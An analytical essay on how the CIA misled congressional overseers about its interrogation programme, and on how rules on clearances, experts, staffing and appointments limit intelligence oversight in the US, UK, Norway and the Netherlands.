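People who attended the early briefings disagree about what officials said in them. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods* described a chart, based on CIA records, that became public in 2009. The chart listed a September 2002 briefing for Porter Goss, then chair of the House committee, and Nancy Pelosi, its senior Democrat. Pelosi recalled hearing only that the CIA might use waterboarding in future. Graham recalled hearing nothing about torture. Goss, who became director of the CIA in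 2004, accused such colleagues of "a disturbing epidemic of amnesia".

The CIA's records may not be good enough to settle the matter. The blog emptywheel (2010) noted that the agency's head of congressional affairs seemed to leave out the September 2002 sessions when listing briefings on interrogation, though it acknowledged that the list may have covered only briefings about interrogation videotapes. Without an agreed written record, each side could later give its own version of the briefings, and nobody outside the room could check either.

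The chart is more specific about February 2003, when it shows officials telling Pat Roberts, the new Senate chair, and John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat, about the methods "in considerable detail", including how interrogators used the waterboard. If that is right, two senators knew about waterboarding more than three years before most of their committee. In a 2003 letter about a separate surveillance programme, Rockefeller complained that he could not consult anyone. He did not become a defender of the interrogations, and in the spring of 2005 he called for the committee to investigate them. Ron Wyden, another Democratic member, supported him on the Senate floor, as Wyden recalled in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In 2006 the CIA refused to give the full committee the documents Rockefeller wanted.

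Until 6 September 2006 the CIA declined to answer other members' questions about interrogation. That day its director, Michael Hayden, briefed the whole committee a few hours before President Bush disclosed the programme to the public. By then 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

Other overseers also depended on the CIA for information. The CIA's inspector general learned of the programme only after a detainee had died, and later published inaccurate figures and claims from CIA staff. Justice Department lawyers relied on CIA statements they did not check when they judged the techniques lawful. A committee that consulted either would mostly have received the CIA's account again.

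The agency and the White House were both responsible for the secrecy. The White House ordered that the secretaries of state and defence receive no details until September 2003. According to a CIA email from that July, the White House feared that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, would "blow his stack".

### How the committee obtained the documents

In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its early interrogations. Hayden assured the Senate committee that written cables between the interrogation sites and headquarters were "a more than adequate representation" of what the tapes had shown, and offered to let members or staff read them. Rockefeller, by then the chair, sent two staff members, who spent nights and weekends for months reading thousands of cables. Dianne Feinstein, who succeeded Rockefeller, said in a Senate speech, *CIA Detention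 and Interrogation Report* (2014), that the cables described treatment far harsher than anything the CIA had told the committee.

On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. It wanted the CIA to send documents to the Senate, as agencies had done in earlier inquiries. Leon Panetta, the new director, proposed instead that staff read them at a building the CIA leased in Virginia. The committee agreed on condition that its staff have a separate computer drive that other CIA personnel could not access.

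The agency hired contractors to read each document several times before release. It eventually supplied 6.2 million pages without an index. The committee's staff asked for a search tool and worked through the material until late 2012. The final version of their report ran to more than 6,700 pages, and the full text is still classified. In December 2014 the committee published its findings and a summary of about 500 pages.

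According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report*, staff found part of the record of Abu Zubaydah's waterboarding only in emails. The cables left it out, despite Hayden's assurance about them. If the committee had accepted the cables as a complete substitute for the tapes, it would have missed this material.

The study concluded that, both before and after the full committee's first briefing, the CIA had given Congress inaccurate information about how interrogators applied the techniques and what they learned from them. The CIA had argued that the techniques were best measured by the number of plots stopped and terrorists caught. The committee examined 20 of the agency's most prominent examples of such successes and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the detainees' information had nothing to do with the success. In the rest, the agency already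 had the information from elsewhere, or the detainee had provided it before interrogators used the techniques.

One example was the capture of Hambali, a leading militant in Southeast Asia. The CIA repeatedly told policymakers that its enhanced interrogation techniques had produced the first lead, when Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, the planner of the September 11 attacks, revealed a money transfer by a man named Majid Khan. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Khan, then in a foreign government's custody, had disclosed the transfer before Mohammad mentioned it.

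This resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model, in which an agency picks the test by which others judge its programmes. The CIA chose to count successes and left out how much of the relevant intelligence had come from other sources. But the model assumes that the agency reports its results truthfully, and the committee's evidence indicates that the CIA did not, so the case is partly one of deception.

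### The search of the committee's computers

Reading original documents in a CIA building made the committee dependent on the agency in a new way, because the agency could remove documents from the committee's system. Agency personnel removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. When staff noticed, CIA officials first denied the removals, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered them, which the White House denied. The agency apologised that May.

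Also in 2010, staff using the search tool found drafts of what became known as the Panetta review. CIA personnel had apparently written it to summarise material going to the committee, and according to Feinstein the review acknowledged significant wrongdoing. The committee never learned whether the CIA had supplied the drafts deliberately or by mistake, or whether a whistleblower had provided them. Most of the review later disappeared from the committee's system. After the CIA's official reply to the study disputed points that the review conceded, staff took a printed portion of the review to the committee's secure offices in the Senate.

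On 15 January 2014, CIA Director John Brennan told Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, the committee's senior Republican, that agency personnel had searched the committee's computers, including the drive that held the committee's drafts and messages. The agency wanted to know whether committee staff had the Panetta review, but had not asked them. The CIA had described the work on those machines as "the property of the Committee" in a recent court filing, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (2014).

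The agency's inspector general referred the search to the Justice Department as a possible crime. The CIA's acting general counsel then referred the committee's staff to the same department. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogations, and the study named him more than 1,600 times. Feinstein called his referral a potential attempt to intimidate the staff. The inspector general later found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's drive, and Brennan apologised.

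### What the CIA and the minority replied

The CIA replied to the study in June 2013, accepting some of it and disputing other important parts. In a memo the CIA released in 2025, Brennan declined to debate whether an earlier administration should have run the programme and promised to review the agency's performance. The CIA maintained that its original account of the order of events in the Hambali case was accurate.

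Six Republican senators published a longer rebuttal, *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), which rejected the finding that the CIA had impeded congressional oversight. They agreed with Brennan's description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief" and complained that it ignored the agency's intense fear in 2002 and 2003 of a second attack. Citing CIA records, they also argued that Abu Zubaydah had provided information after harsh interrogation that helped investigators catch the al-Qaeda figure Ramzi bin al-Shibh. The committee's majority, also citing CIA records, replied that bin al-Shibh's capture did not result from anything Abu Zubaydah said during or after that interrogation.

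The minority objected to the study's method mainly because the committee had interviewed no CIA officials. In 2009 the attorney general reopened a criminal inquiry into some interrogations. Republicans expected important witnesses to refuse to talk as a result, so they stopped taking an active part in the study. The inquiry closed in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study, and the minority thought the committee could have held interviews then. Feinstein answered that the research was largely complete and that staff had used transcripts of the inspector general's interviews with CIA officers.

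The lack of interviews weakens some conclusions more than others. Documents can establish when the CIA briefed a senator and which of two detainees spoke first. They are less reliable evidence of whether an official who gave a false account knew it was false. The evidence that briefings were inaccurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that each inaccuracy was a lie. The parties still dispute the value of the interrogations.

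### How the committee broke its dependence

Some of the emails do show intent, which Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture. CIA staff discussed outlasting Graham. In 2005 the deputy director of the agency's counterterrorism centre wrote that officials should give reporters their side because "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered", and warned that Congress might cut the agency's powers and budget.

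The evidence that these efforts won over the committee is much weaker. A year after the full committee's first briefing, House and Senate negotiators voted to restrict the CIA to interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Both chambers passed the measure in February 2008, and Bush vetoed it. The legislators acted while officials were still giving them inaccurate briefings and before anyone had studied the six million pages. Excluding most members from briefings seems to have protected the programme better than trying to persuade them in briefings.

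Party loyalty explains only part of what followed. Democrats led an investigation of a Republican president's programme, most Republicans opposed the result, and the committee approved the study in 2012 by only 9 votes to 6. But the first vote was nearly unanimous, and in 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the summary for declassification. The majority held eight of the 15 seats, so at least three of the 11 votes came from the minority. Feinstein also publicly accused the CIA of misconduct while a Democrat was president, which a senator concerned only with protecting her party would have had reason to avoid.

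Several unusual conditions made the investigation possible. A newspaper had revealed the destruction of the tapes, which gave the committee the kind of outside warning that overseers of secret programmes usually lack. Hayden let the committee read the cables because he wanted to defend the agency. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009, so exposing it could no longer disrupt a working operation, and the CIA's new director had not run it. The committee also had strong support in the vote to investigate, a written agreement and a few staff members who could work on the investigation for years. Daniel Jones, who led it, worked on it for more than six years.

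Those conditions are hard to reproduce. The CIA put the study's cost at more than $40 million, and the programme had been over for nearly four years when the committee approved the study. The committee's staff again examined the evidence behind the agencies' conclusions in its later inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election, but that inquiry was mainly about a foreign government's conduct. No later congressional investigation of an agency's own programme is known to have used internal records on this scale. The case shows that a misled committee can recover its independence, but it gives little reason to expect this while an operation is still running.

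### Briefing practice up to 2026

Congress has since made it harder for agencies to hide a programme's existence from the committees. Agencies have had to give regular briefings on compartments since 2022, and the U.S. Code now also requires each agency to send Congress an annual list of its active compartments and those it closed during the year. An agency may not spend money on a compartment created since December 2024 until it has notified Congress. It also may not move a capability between compartments without notice, except in urgent counterintelligence cases or some reorganisations. These rules would help the senator discover that Tidewrack exists and ask about it, but the agency would still write the description and choose the figures in the briefing.

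Members of Congress also argue over what each committee should be told. The armed services, foreign affairs, judiciary, homeland security and appropriations committees share responsibility for intelligence with the two specialist committees. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics think this weakens the specialist committees, while others believe it means more legislators know what the agencies are doing. Briefing several committees could also expose a slanted account, if the committees were free to compare what officials had told them.

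In November 2026, House Republicans left the intelligence committee out of a closed briefing with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and invited only the foreign affairs committee and a select committee on China. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang briefing* that Democrats had no part in the decision. Jim Himes, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, argued that its regular classified briefings left it best placed to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. He blamed the committee's Republican chair for the exclusion. The party in control of a chamber, like an agency, can therefore limit what overseers hear by keeping out members who have the background to challenge a witness.

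Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urged the new Congress to demand answers about what Curlee called an assault on the intelligence community. From January, Democrats will decide which House committees attend such briefings. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, is setting up a select committee on AI, and the existing committees may be reluctant to give it any of their authority.

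## Why cleared overseers cannot consult outside experts

A legislator who doubts an official's account of farm subsidies can ask an economist or a farmer. The senator briefed on Tidewrack, the invented router programme, would want to ask a network engineer how many American messages the tap is likely to pick up, and a lawyer whether the collection is legal. Several layers of rules hinder both conversations. The executive branch controls some, and Congress imposed others on itself.

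### The rules and who can lift them

Even with a clearance, the engineer could not hear about Tidewrack unless the agency agreed that the engineer had a need to know. Senate policy leaves that decision to whichever agency holds the secret, even when the person asking works for the Senate, according to POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020), a guide from a government watchdog group. The agency can reverse its decision, and the president can overrule it. A committee can only bargain, most forcefully by withholding money. Congress has sometimes obtained information that way, as Wills and Buckland (2012) note in *Access to Information by Intelligence and Security Service Oversight Bodies*, a mainly European survey.

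Congress also limits which of its own staff can be cleared. As of May 2026, the House does not process clearance requests for a retiring member's aides during the member's last year. It also counts anyone who works for both a member and a committee as personal staff, which makes them ineligible for access to compartments. In both chambers, requests to clear committee staff must come from the committee's chair, who may belong to the other party. Congress could relax these limits itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, a senator can ask either party leader to waive the cap on cleared aides. NPEC, a policy research group, reports that a bipartisan majority of senators asked for one aide in every office to be cleared for compartmented information. The agency could still refuse to tell those aides about Tidewrack.

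Senators also cannot share secret material with outside experts such as engineers. Senate rules forbid members to keep Top Secret papers in their personal offices or to discuss anything above Secret there. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* quotes a 1992 account of the effects by Mary Sturtevant, a committee staffer. She said busy senators had to read papers in the committee's rooms or with a security officer present, and often heard hurried oral summaries without taking notes. The House intelligence committee decides whether a visiting member may take notes on its files or bring a cleared aide. When officials brief only a few leaders, the executive branch has usually set the terms.

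Congress employs professional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2001 the GAO told Congress that it had a statutory right to agency records. POGO's *Director of National Intelligence Is Beyond GAO's Purview* reported that the intelligence director's office later cited Justice Department advice that the GAO could not review intelligence activities. Instead of settling the dispute itself, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write the rules on access. The U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021) requires the Director to consult the head of the GAO before issuing or amending those rules.

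The resulting directive, ODNI's *ICD 114*, gives auditors some access but generally withholds material within the intelligence committees' purview when auditors want to review core activities, including intelligence collection. McClanahan, who quoted that clause in testimony for House appropriators, called it a severely restrictive reading of the auditors' authority. The GAO has since examined the agencies' use of contractors, and the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) described the GAO's role in intelligence as revived. Auditors seem to get further with questions about management than about operations, so they could probably count Tidewrack's contractors but not the messages it collects. The Director could open the programme to them, or Congress could pass a new law to do so.

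Anyone who does gain access must keep what they learn secret. Representatives and House staff swear an oath of secrecy. Senators do not, but their intelligence committee can refer them to the ethics committee for disclosing its secrets. Staff sign nondisclosure agreements and can lose their clearances and jobs. Under federal law, giving an unauthorised person classified information about communications intelligence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings, but that protection would not cover a phone call to an engineer.

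The executive branch can remove the danger by declassifying the information. *Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser, Associate Professor, University of Minnesota Law School* (2008), given to a Senate subcommittee, explains that committees and whole chambers also have procedures for releasing secrets. But committees also keep some of their own information secret. In June 2013 the Senate intelligence committee blocked its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from speaking on the record to a news site about how oversight worked. A spokesman said the information was "committee sensitive".

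### Rockefeller's letter to Cheney

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept international communications of people in the United States without a warrant. Officials told only a few congressional leaders. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the Senate intelligence committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney on 17 July 2003, after what Talking Points Memo described as his first briefing on the programme.

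In his handwritten letter, Rockefeller told Cheney that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". Because of the security restrictions and his "inability to consult staff or counsel", he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, "much less endorse" it (Media Matters, 2006). He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms to prove he had written it. According to a timeline kept by the digital rights group EFF, the journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever answered.

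When the programme became public in December 2005, Bush defended it and stressed that officials had briefed Congress about a dozen times. Rockefeller thought this falsely implied that he had consented. NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* explained that he could now fetch the letter and release it because the president had acknowledged the programme. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, announced that she had also written to the administration, but The Washington Times (2005) reported that she could not show anyone her letter because it was still classified. The overseers therefore needed the administration to act before they could prove that they had objected.

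Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, replied within a day in a statement that the American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller* printed in full. He wrote that a senator had significant tools and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller, he said, could have taken his doubts to Roberts or other members who knew of the programme, objected to Cheney during a briefing, or pursued legislation. Roberts remembered no such objection and recalled Rockefeller often voicing support for the programme to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier.

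### Which tools Rockefeller could have used

Senators Rockefeller and Roberts disagreed about whether they were allowed to discuss the programme with each other. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2009), the record of a 2007 hearing, Rockefeller maintained that briefed members could not discuss it even with a colleague who had received the same briefing. If Roberts was right that they could, a conversation might have won Rockefeller an ally. It would not have given him advice from a technician or a lawyer, and Roberts had learned about the programme from the same officials.

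Rockefeller objected in his letter to Cheney. No public record of the briefings shows whether he also objected aloud or, as Roberts recalled, praised the programme. Objecting can make officials explain themselves, but Rockefeller would still have had nobody to help him judge the explanation.

Legislation was the least practical of the three, because a bill to limit the programme would have had to describe it to senators who were not allowed to know it existed. Rockefeller could have blocked an unrelated bill or a nominee without giving the reason, or refused to attend more briefings until he could bring a lawyer. He could also have asked a law professor, as a general question, whether a president may order wiretaps without a warrant, which scholars debated in public once the story broke. But the professor could not have judged the programme's technical details, and a pointed question from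 a senator on the intelligence committee might itself have revealed something secret.

Even after the programme became public, Rockefeller could not get his committee to investigate it. In *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote*, Rockefeller (2006) complained that the chair had used a procedural manoeuvre to prevent a vote on his proposal. The chair, Roberts, had criticised him two months earlier for not pursuing his concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee held several hearings, but Kitrosser points out that it does not receive the regular intelligence notifications that the intelligence committee is meant to get. In May 2006, nearly three years after the letter and five months after the programme became public, the White House agreed to brief both full intelligence committees. Rockefeller welcomed the decision in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's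 Statement on the Administration's Decision to Brief the Full Intelligence Committees* (2006).

Roberts had a fair point that Rockefeller could have protested harder. Two and a half years passed between the letter and its release, and the ban on consulting counsel does not explain why he apparently did so little to get the ban lifted. Party loyalty cannot explain it either, since he was not in the president's party. Kitrosser argues that accepting secrecy is usually the safest political course for members of Congress. But Rockefeller could not have used any of the tools on Roberts's list to find out whether the programme was legal or whether it worked.

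### When an overseer knows the answer is false

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Ron Wyden, another Democrat on the committee, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before, and knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. After the hearing, Wyden's staff gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but the office did not change it.

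Wyden knew without an expert's help that the answer was wrong, but he could not tell the public without revealing a classified programme. Raising it in closed session would only have told his colleagues something they could already learn from their own briefings. The committee could have started the process of releasing the information, but that required a majority, and most members supported the programme. The Constitution would have protected Wyden from prosecution for a speech on the Senate floor, though the Senate could still have punished him, even expelling him by a two-thirds vote. For two years he had been warning in general terms that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of surveillance law, and few people outside the committee could tell what he meant.

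In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents that exposed the programme. Clapper first called his answer the "least untruthful" one possible in public. He later apologised to the committee for a clearly erroneous reply and said he had not been thinking of the phone records. Wyden had put him in a difficult position, because a truthful yes would have disclosed a secret, but Clapper could have declined to answer in public.

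For years, judges of the surveillance court had repeatedly approved the programme, and officials had briefed the intelligence committees in detail. CNAS's *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (2019), a think-tank paper by the lawyer Carrie Cordero, describes how the public's anger at first surprised insiders, who thought oversight had worked as designed. Two years after the leak, Congress ended the bulk collection. The rules that prevented Wyden from speaking had also kept the overseers who approved the programme from learning how outsiders would judge it.

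### The case for a small circle

Legislators have sometimes leaked secrets, and leaks can get people killed. In 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too close to the surface. The admiral who commanded the Pacific submarines later blamed the remark for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. It is uncertain whether the Japanese navy learned of the remark, but the information would have been useful to them.

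Tidewrack would be just as fragile. If the senator asked an engineer about a flaw in one make of router, the question alone might reveal the secret, and the engineers who know the router best probably work for its manufacturer. Exposing an informant can be worse than exposing a method, because the informant may be killed. Wills and Buckland also describe agencies' fear of "fishing expeditions" by politicians looking for material to use against opponents. Hungary responded by requiring two-thirds of its parliamentary committee to agree before the committee could demand certain information about methods.

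Wider access could also leave overseers knowing less. Cordero expects that if every member of Congress had equal access to secrets, the executive branch would severely cut back what it told any of them, including the intelligence committees. Kitrosser similarly worries that if briefings for small groups were abolished, officials might tell nobody.

These arguments explain why agencies exclude the public better than they explain why agencies exclude a senator's lawyer. Kitrosser notes that Congress is generally thought to have a good record of keeping secrets and that the executive branch routinely leaks for political reasons. Wills and Buckland found few examples of overseers leaking sensitive information, particularly compared with leaks from governments and their agencies. But one would expect more leaks from agencies because far more people inside them know secrets, and nobody has published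 a leak rate per person that would account for this difference.

The added risk of briefing more people also depends on how many already know. Rockefeller complained in 2007 that hundreds or even thousands of executive employees knew about programmes that officials would not share with his whole committee. Suppose 1,000 officials know a secret and everyone who knows it is equally likely to leak. Telling 15 senators and 15 of their staff would then raise the risk by about 3%. If only 60 officials knew, the same briefing would raise it by half. The case for exclusion is therefore strong for the few operations that very few people know about, and weak for a large programme with many employees. Excluding staff on security grounds is also strange, because they undergo background checks and members of Congress do not.

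### Cleared lawyers and technical advisers

Kitrosser proposed a legal presumption that staff may attend any briefing the law requires. The executive branch could object, but it would have to put its reasons in writing and negotiate terms with the legislators involved. The public might eventually see the correspondence. Under this rule, Rockefeller could have brought the committee's counsel to the briefing, or at least obtained a written refusal. The counsel could have answered his legal question, but a technical question would have been harder because most committee staff are not engineers.

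There are also too few cleared staff. Sturtevant estimated in 1992 that about a dozen full-time budget staff, spread across four committees, were reviewing the work of tens of thousands of people. These staff looked closely at new projects but did not examine most continuing programmes. By 2007 the Senate intelligence committee alone had almost 50 professional staff for all its work. Cordero sees no credible evidence that clearing dozens more congressional staff would cause undue harm, provided they passed the same checks as executive officials.

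Many oversight staff used to work for the agencies they oversee. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that they bring needed expertise, but warns that those who hope to return to their old employers may be too compliant. It could name hardly any staff who had come from careers in civil liberties or government accountability.

The Senate intelligence committee also has a Technical Advisory Group. Rockefeller described it in 2007 as five or six "absolutely brilliant people entirely outside of Government" who spoke freely to the committee. In its report on 2017 and 2018, the committee described the members as consultants, prominent scientists, technical experts and former intelligence officials. So the group has included people who once worked for the agencies, though they may be the ones who know which questions to ask.

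The group did its best-known work with evidence that no agency controlled. Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the committee millions of pieces of data on Russian influence campaigns. Teams at Data for Democracy, Graphika and the Oxford Internet Institute analysed the data for the committee, which released two reports in December 2018. Tidewrack would be a much harder test of such advisers, because they would be checking an agency's claims about itself against records the agency held. Any advice the group has given on such programmes is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has contradicted an agency.

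Most of the European oversight bodies that Wills and Buckland surveyed can call in outside experts, who normally need a clearance. In Luxembourg the parliamentary committee must first consult the director of the intelligence service and then approve the expert by a two-thirds majority. The American surveillance court appoints cleared outside advocates to argue against the government in some cases.

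### When the agency controls the expert's access

A cleared engineer who neither works for the agency nor wants to may still depend on it for everything their advice is based on. The agency decides which compartments the engineer may enter and whether to supply raw logs or a summary. The engineer also cannot ask a colleague to check the results unless the agency grants the colleague access. An adviser who needs a clearance for other work has another reason to be cautious, since losing it could end their career.

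The earlier persuasion example shows how much control over access can matter. There, an expert who exposed 80% of unsound programmes cut approvals from 60 to 44. Suppose the agency lets that expert examine only half of its programmes, chosen at random, and the overseer does not know which half. The expert now exposes only 40% of the unsound ones. That is less than the four-sevenths needed to make any difference, so an agency that plans for this level of exposure gets all 60 approvals again.

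If the overseer knows which programmes the expert never saw, approvals fall to 52, 22 of them from the half the expert examined. A committee that hires an expert should therefore keep a list of every request for access the agency refused. A real agency would not choose at random which programmes to withhold, and would have good reason to keep the expert away from its worst ones. The overseer could treat each refusal as a warning, but officials may also refuse because they fear for a source.

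Wills and Buckland suggest that a minister, rather than the agency, make such decisions and give detailed written reasons for any refusal. They also want overseers to be able to challenge a refusal in court and tell the public that it happened. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that the government must give substantiated reasons when it withholds information from a parliamentary inquiry. A minister who approved the programme may be no more willing than the agency to let an engineer examine it, but a judge could at least test the reasons.

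The Dutch and Belgian review committees have offices inside the intelligence services, where they can log in to the services' files directly. They do not have to request each document, so officials have less opportunity to filter what the committees see. Wills and Buckland caution that even these overseers may need the services' help to find and interpret records, and that direct access is useful only if the services kept the records.

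## How overseers are chosen, cleared and removed

The agency cannot dismiss a senator who keeps questioning what officials say about Tidewrack, the invented router programme, because voters elect senators and party leaders assign their committee seats. Most other overseers, and nearly all of the senator's staff, are less secure because people on the government's side may choose them, vet them, set their budgets or remove them.

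The people who choose and remove overseers seldom work for the agency. They are usually presidents, prime ministers or party leaders, whose interests can differ from the agency's. An inspector who goes easy on an agency to please a president is captured, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, only if the agency helped bring that about. Political pressure also needs a different remedy, because taking vetting away from an agency would reduce its influence over its overseers but would not limit a president's power to fire them.

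### Who holds a veto in four countries

Party leaders pick the members of both US intelligence committees, and neither the president nor the agencies have a formal say. Congress hires the staff and sets the budgets, but the executive branch can refuse any staff member a clearance. Inspectors general have much less protection, because the president nominates those at the largest agencies and can remove them. The chief justice alone selects the judges of the surveillance court.

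Norway's parliament elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, and the law bars anyone who has worked for the secret services from serving on it. The committee hires its own staff with money from parliament. Members need the highest level of clearance, so vetting officials could in principle obstruct someone parliament had elected. Doing so would be risky for the officials, because the committee also reviews clearance decisions.

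Norwegians have reason to be wary of security checks on overseers. In the 1990s their police surveillance service asked Germany for any East German secret police files on Berge Furre while he was serving on a parliamentary commission investigating the service. When this came out in 1996, the head of the service and a cabinet minister resigned.

In the Netherlands, the national ombudsman and two of the country's most senior legal figures recommend candidates for the review committee, the CTIVD. The lower house of parliament draws up a shortlist for each vacancy, and ministers choose from it. Members serve for six years, and ministers can dismiss them only on grounds set out in law. But the AIVD, the civilian intelligence service, carries out security screening for sensitive civilian posts, so it helps decide who may join the committee that reviews it. A rejected candidate can go to court.

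| Overseer | Appointment | Clearance | Staff and money | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional committees | No veto: party leaders choose | Members need none; executive veto over staff | No veto: Congress decides | No veto: party leaders or the chamber decide |
| US inspectors general at the largest agencies | President's veto | Executive veto | Shared: president proposes the budget, Congress votes on it | President decides |
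| British committee | Prime minister's veto | Staff need government vetting | Cabinet Office decides | No veto: takes a vote in Parliament |
| Norwegian committee | No veto: parliament elects | State officials vet members | No veto: parliament funds, committee hires | No veto |
| Dutch committee | Shared: ministers choose from parliament's shortlist | An overseen service does the screening | Shared: the prime minister's ministry submits the budget, parliament votes on it | Ministers decide, on legal grounds only |

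The agencies have a formal role only in clearance. Politicians or their departments hold the government's power over choosing and removing overseers. Governments can also change an overseer's powers without removing the overseer. In 2022 Bert Hubert resigned from a separate Dutch board, which approves surveillance requests in advance, to protest a bill that would have removed part of its role.

### The British committee and the Cabinet Office

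Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament. It oversees MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and intelligence units in several government departments. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains that the prime minister nominates members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and that Parliament then appoints them. The prime minister can therefore keep anyone off the committee by not nominating them, but cannot add a member without Parliament's approval.

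The members elect their own chair. In July 2020 they chose Julian Lewis, a Conservative, over Chris Grayling, the candidate Boris Johnson's government preferred. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary party the same day, but he remained chair.

Delay also gives a prime minister influence. Britain had no committee from November 2019 to July 2020, or from the end of May to mid-December 2024, because each election dissolved the old one and the government was slow to set up the next. The committee also cannot publish a report until the prime minister has checked it for material that would harm the agencies' work. It sent Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020.

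The committee and the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, are in dispute over staff and money. The Cabinet Office has employed the committee's staff since 1994, when the committee oversaw only the three spy agencies. In 2013 the committee also began to oversee two units inside the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. Both sides agreed that an overseer should not sit inside a department it oversees. A plan to move the staff to Parliament failed, and the government promised that safeguards would apply until it could find another solution.

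In 2013, ministers agreed to give the committee a budget of £1.84 million and the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff. By 2024/25, the Cabinet Office had cut these to £1.425 million and nine staff. Over the same period, the two Cabinet Office units grew from about 150 people to about 350, going from roughly ten times the size of the committee's staff to 39 times. The organisations the committee oversees were also spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014.

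In March 2024 the committee voted unanimously to set up an independent office linked to Parliament. Shortly before that year's election, the deputy prime minister personally agreed to 15 extra posts, but officials did not act on the decision. Lewis, by then a former chair, described a "serious conflict of interest" and asked the Commons to remove it by adding a clause to a bill it was already considering.

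The new chair, Lord Beamish, issued a public statement on 1 May 2025 that included a section headed "Oversight crisis". In the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee* (2025), he accused the Cabinet Office of "continued interference" and said the promised safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled". He warned that without more money the committee would not be able to "keep its doors open". Written confirmation of the 15 posts arrived 12 days later.

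The government did not publicly answer the charge of interference. A spokesperson quoted in The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference* thanked the members for their scrutiny and promised to keep engaging constructively. Two months later the Cabinet Office gave Parliament a similar one-sentence answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2025). On 14 July 2025 Keir Starmer became the first prime minister to meet the committee since 2014. He agreed to extra resources for the committee and accepted that its independence must be beyond question, according to its *Press Notice Following the Committee’s Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2025).

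By 2026 the committee had won more money but not control of its staff. In February a minister said that the government had raised the staffing budget and was still considering whether someone else should employ the staff (reproduced in Lewis, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). The next day Beamish told the Lords that talks on moving the staff were continuing (*Lord Mandelson*, 2026). In April the government was still looking for the "best operating model" (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). It was also reviewing the 2013 memorandum that lists the bodies the committee may oversee. Successive governments had moved security work to teams outside that list.

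The arrangement became more awkward in 2026, when the Commons ordered the government to release papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The committee had to examine redactions that the government wanted on grounds of national security or international relations. In May a minister would not say whether the committee's new money covered legal advice from outside the government, according to Parallel Parliament. On 5 November the Cabinet Office's top official, Catherine Little (2026), wrote to Beamish that more papers were coming and that Cabinet Office officials would contact the committee's secretariat about them. It appears that no move of the committee's staff had been announced by then, so the Cabinet Office probably still employed both those officials and the secretariat.

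The staffing and funding figures are solid evidence of pressure on the committee, but the charge of interference is harder to assess. The Intelligence and Security Committee reported "exceptional pressure" on its staff without explaining who applied it or how. It also blamed its worst staff shortage on strict rules on leave and office attendance, which made recruitment difficult. Dan Lomas, an intelligence scholar, told The Record that the committee was struggling to find a voice on some issues and needed to "look at itself", although he valued its reports.

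Nothing published suggests that the spy agencies were behind the cuts. The committee says their heads often say that its scrutiny gives them a "licence to operate", so they had something to lose if it collapsed. The committee remained critical as it shrank, and in July 2023 it called the resources devoted to countering China "completely inadequate". The Cabinet Office weakened the committee, which was at times unable to perform its legal functions, but did not win it over.

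### Former intelligence employees on US committee staffs

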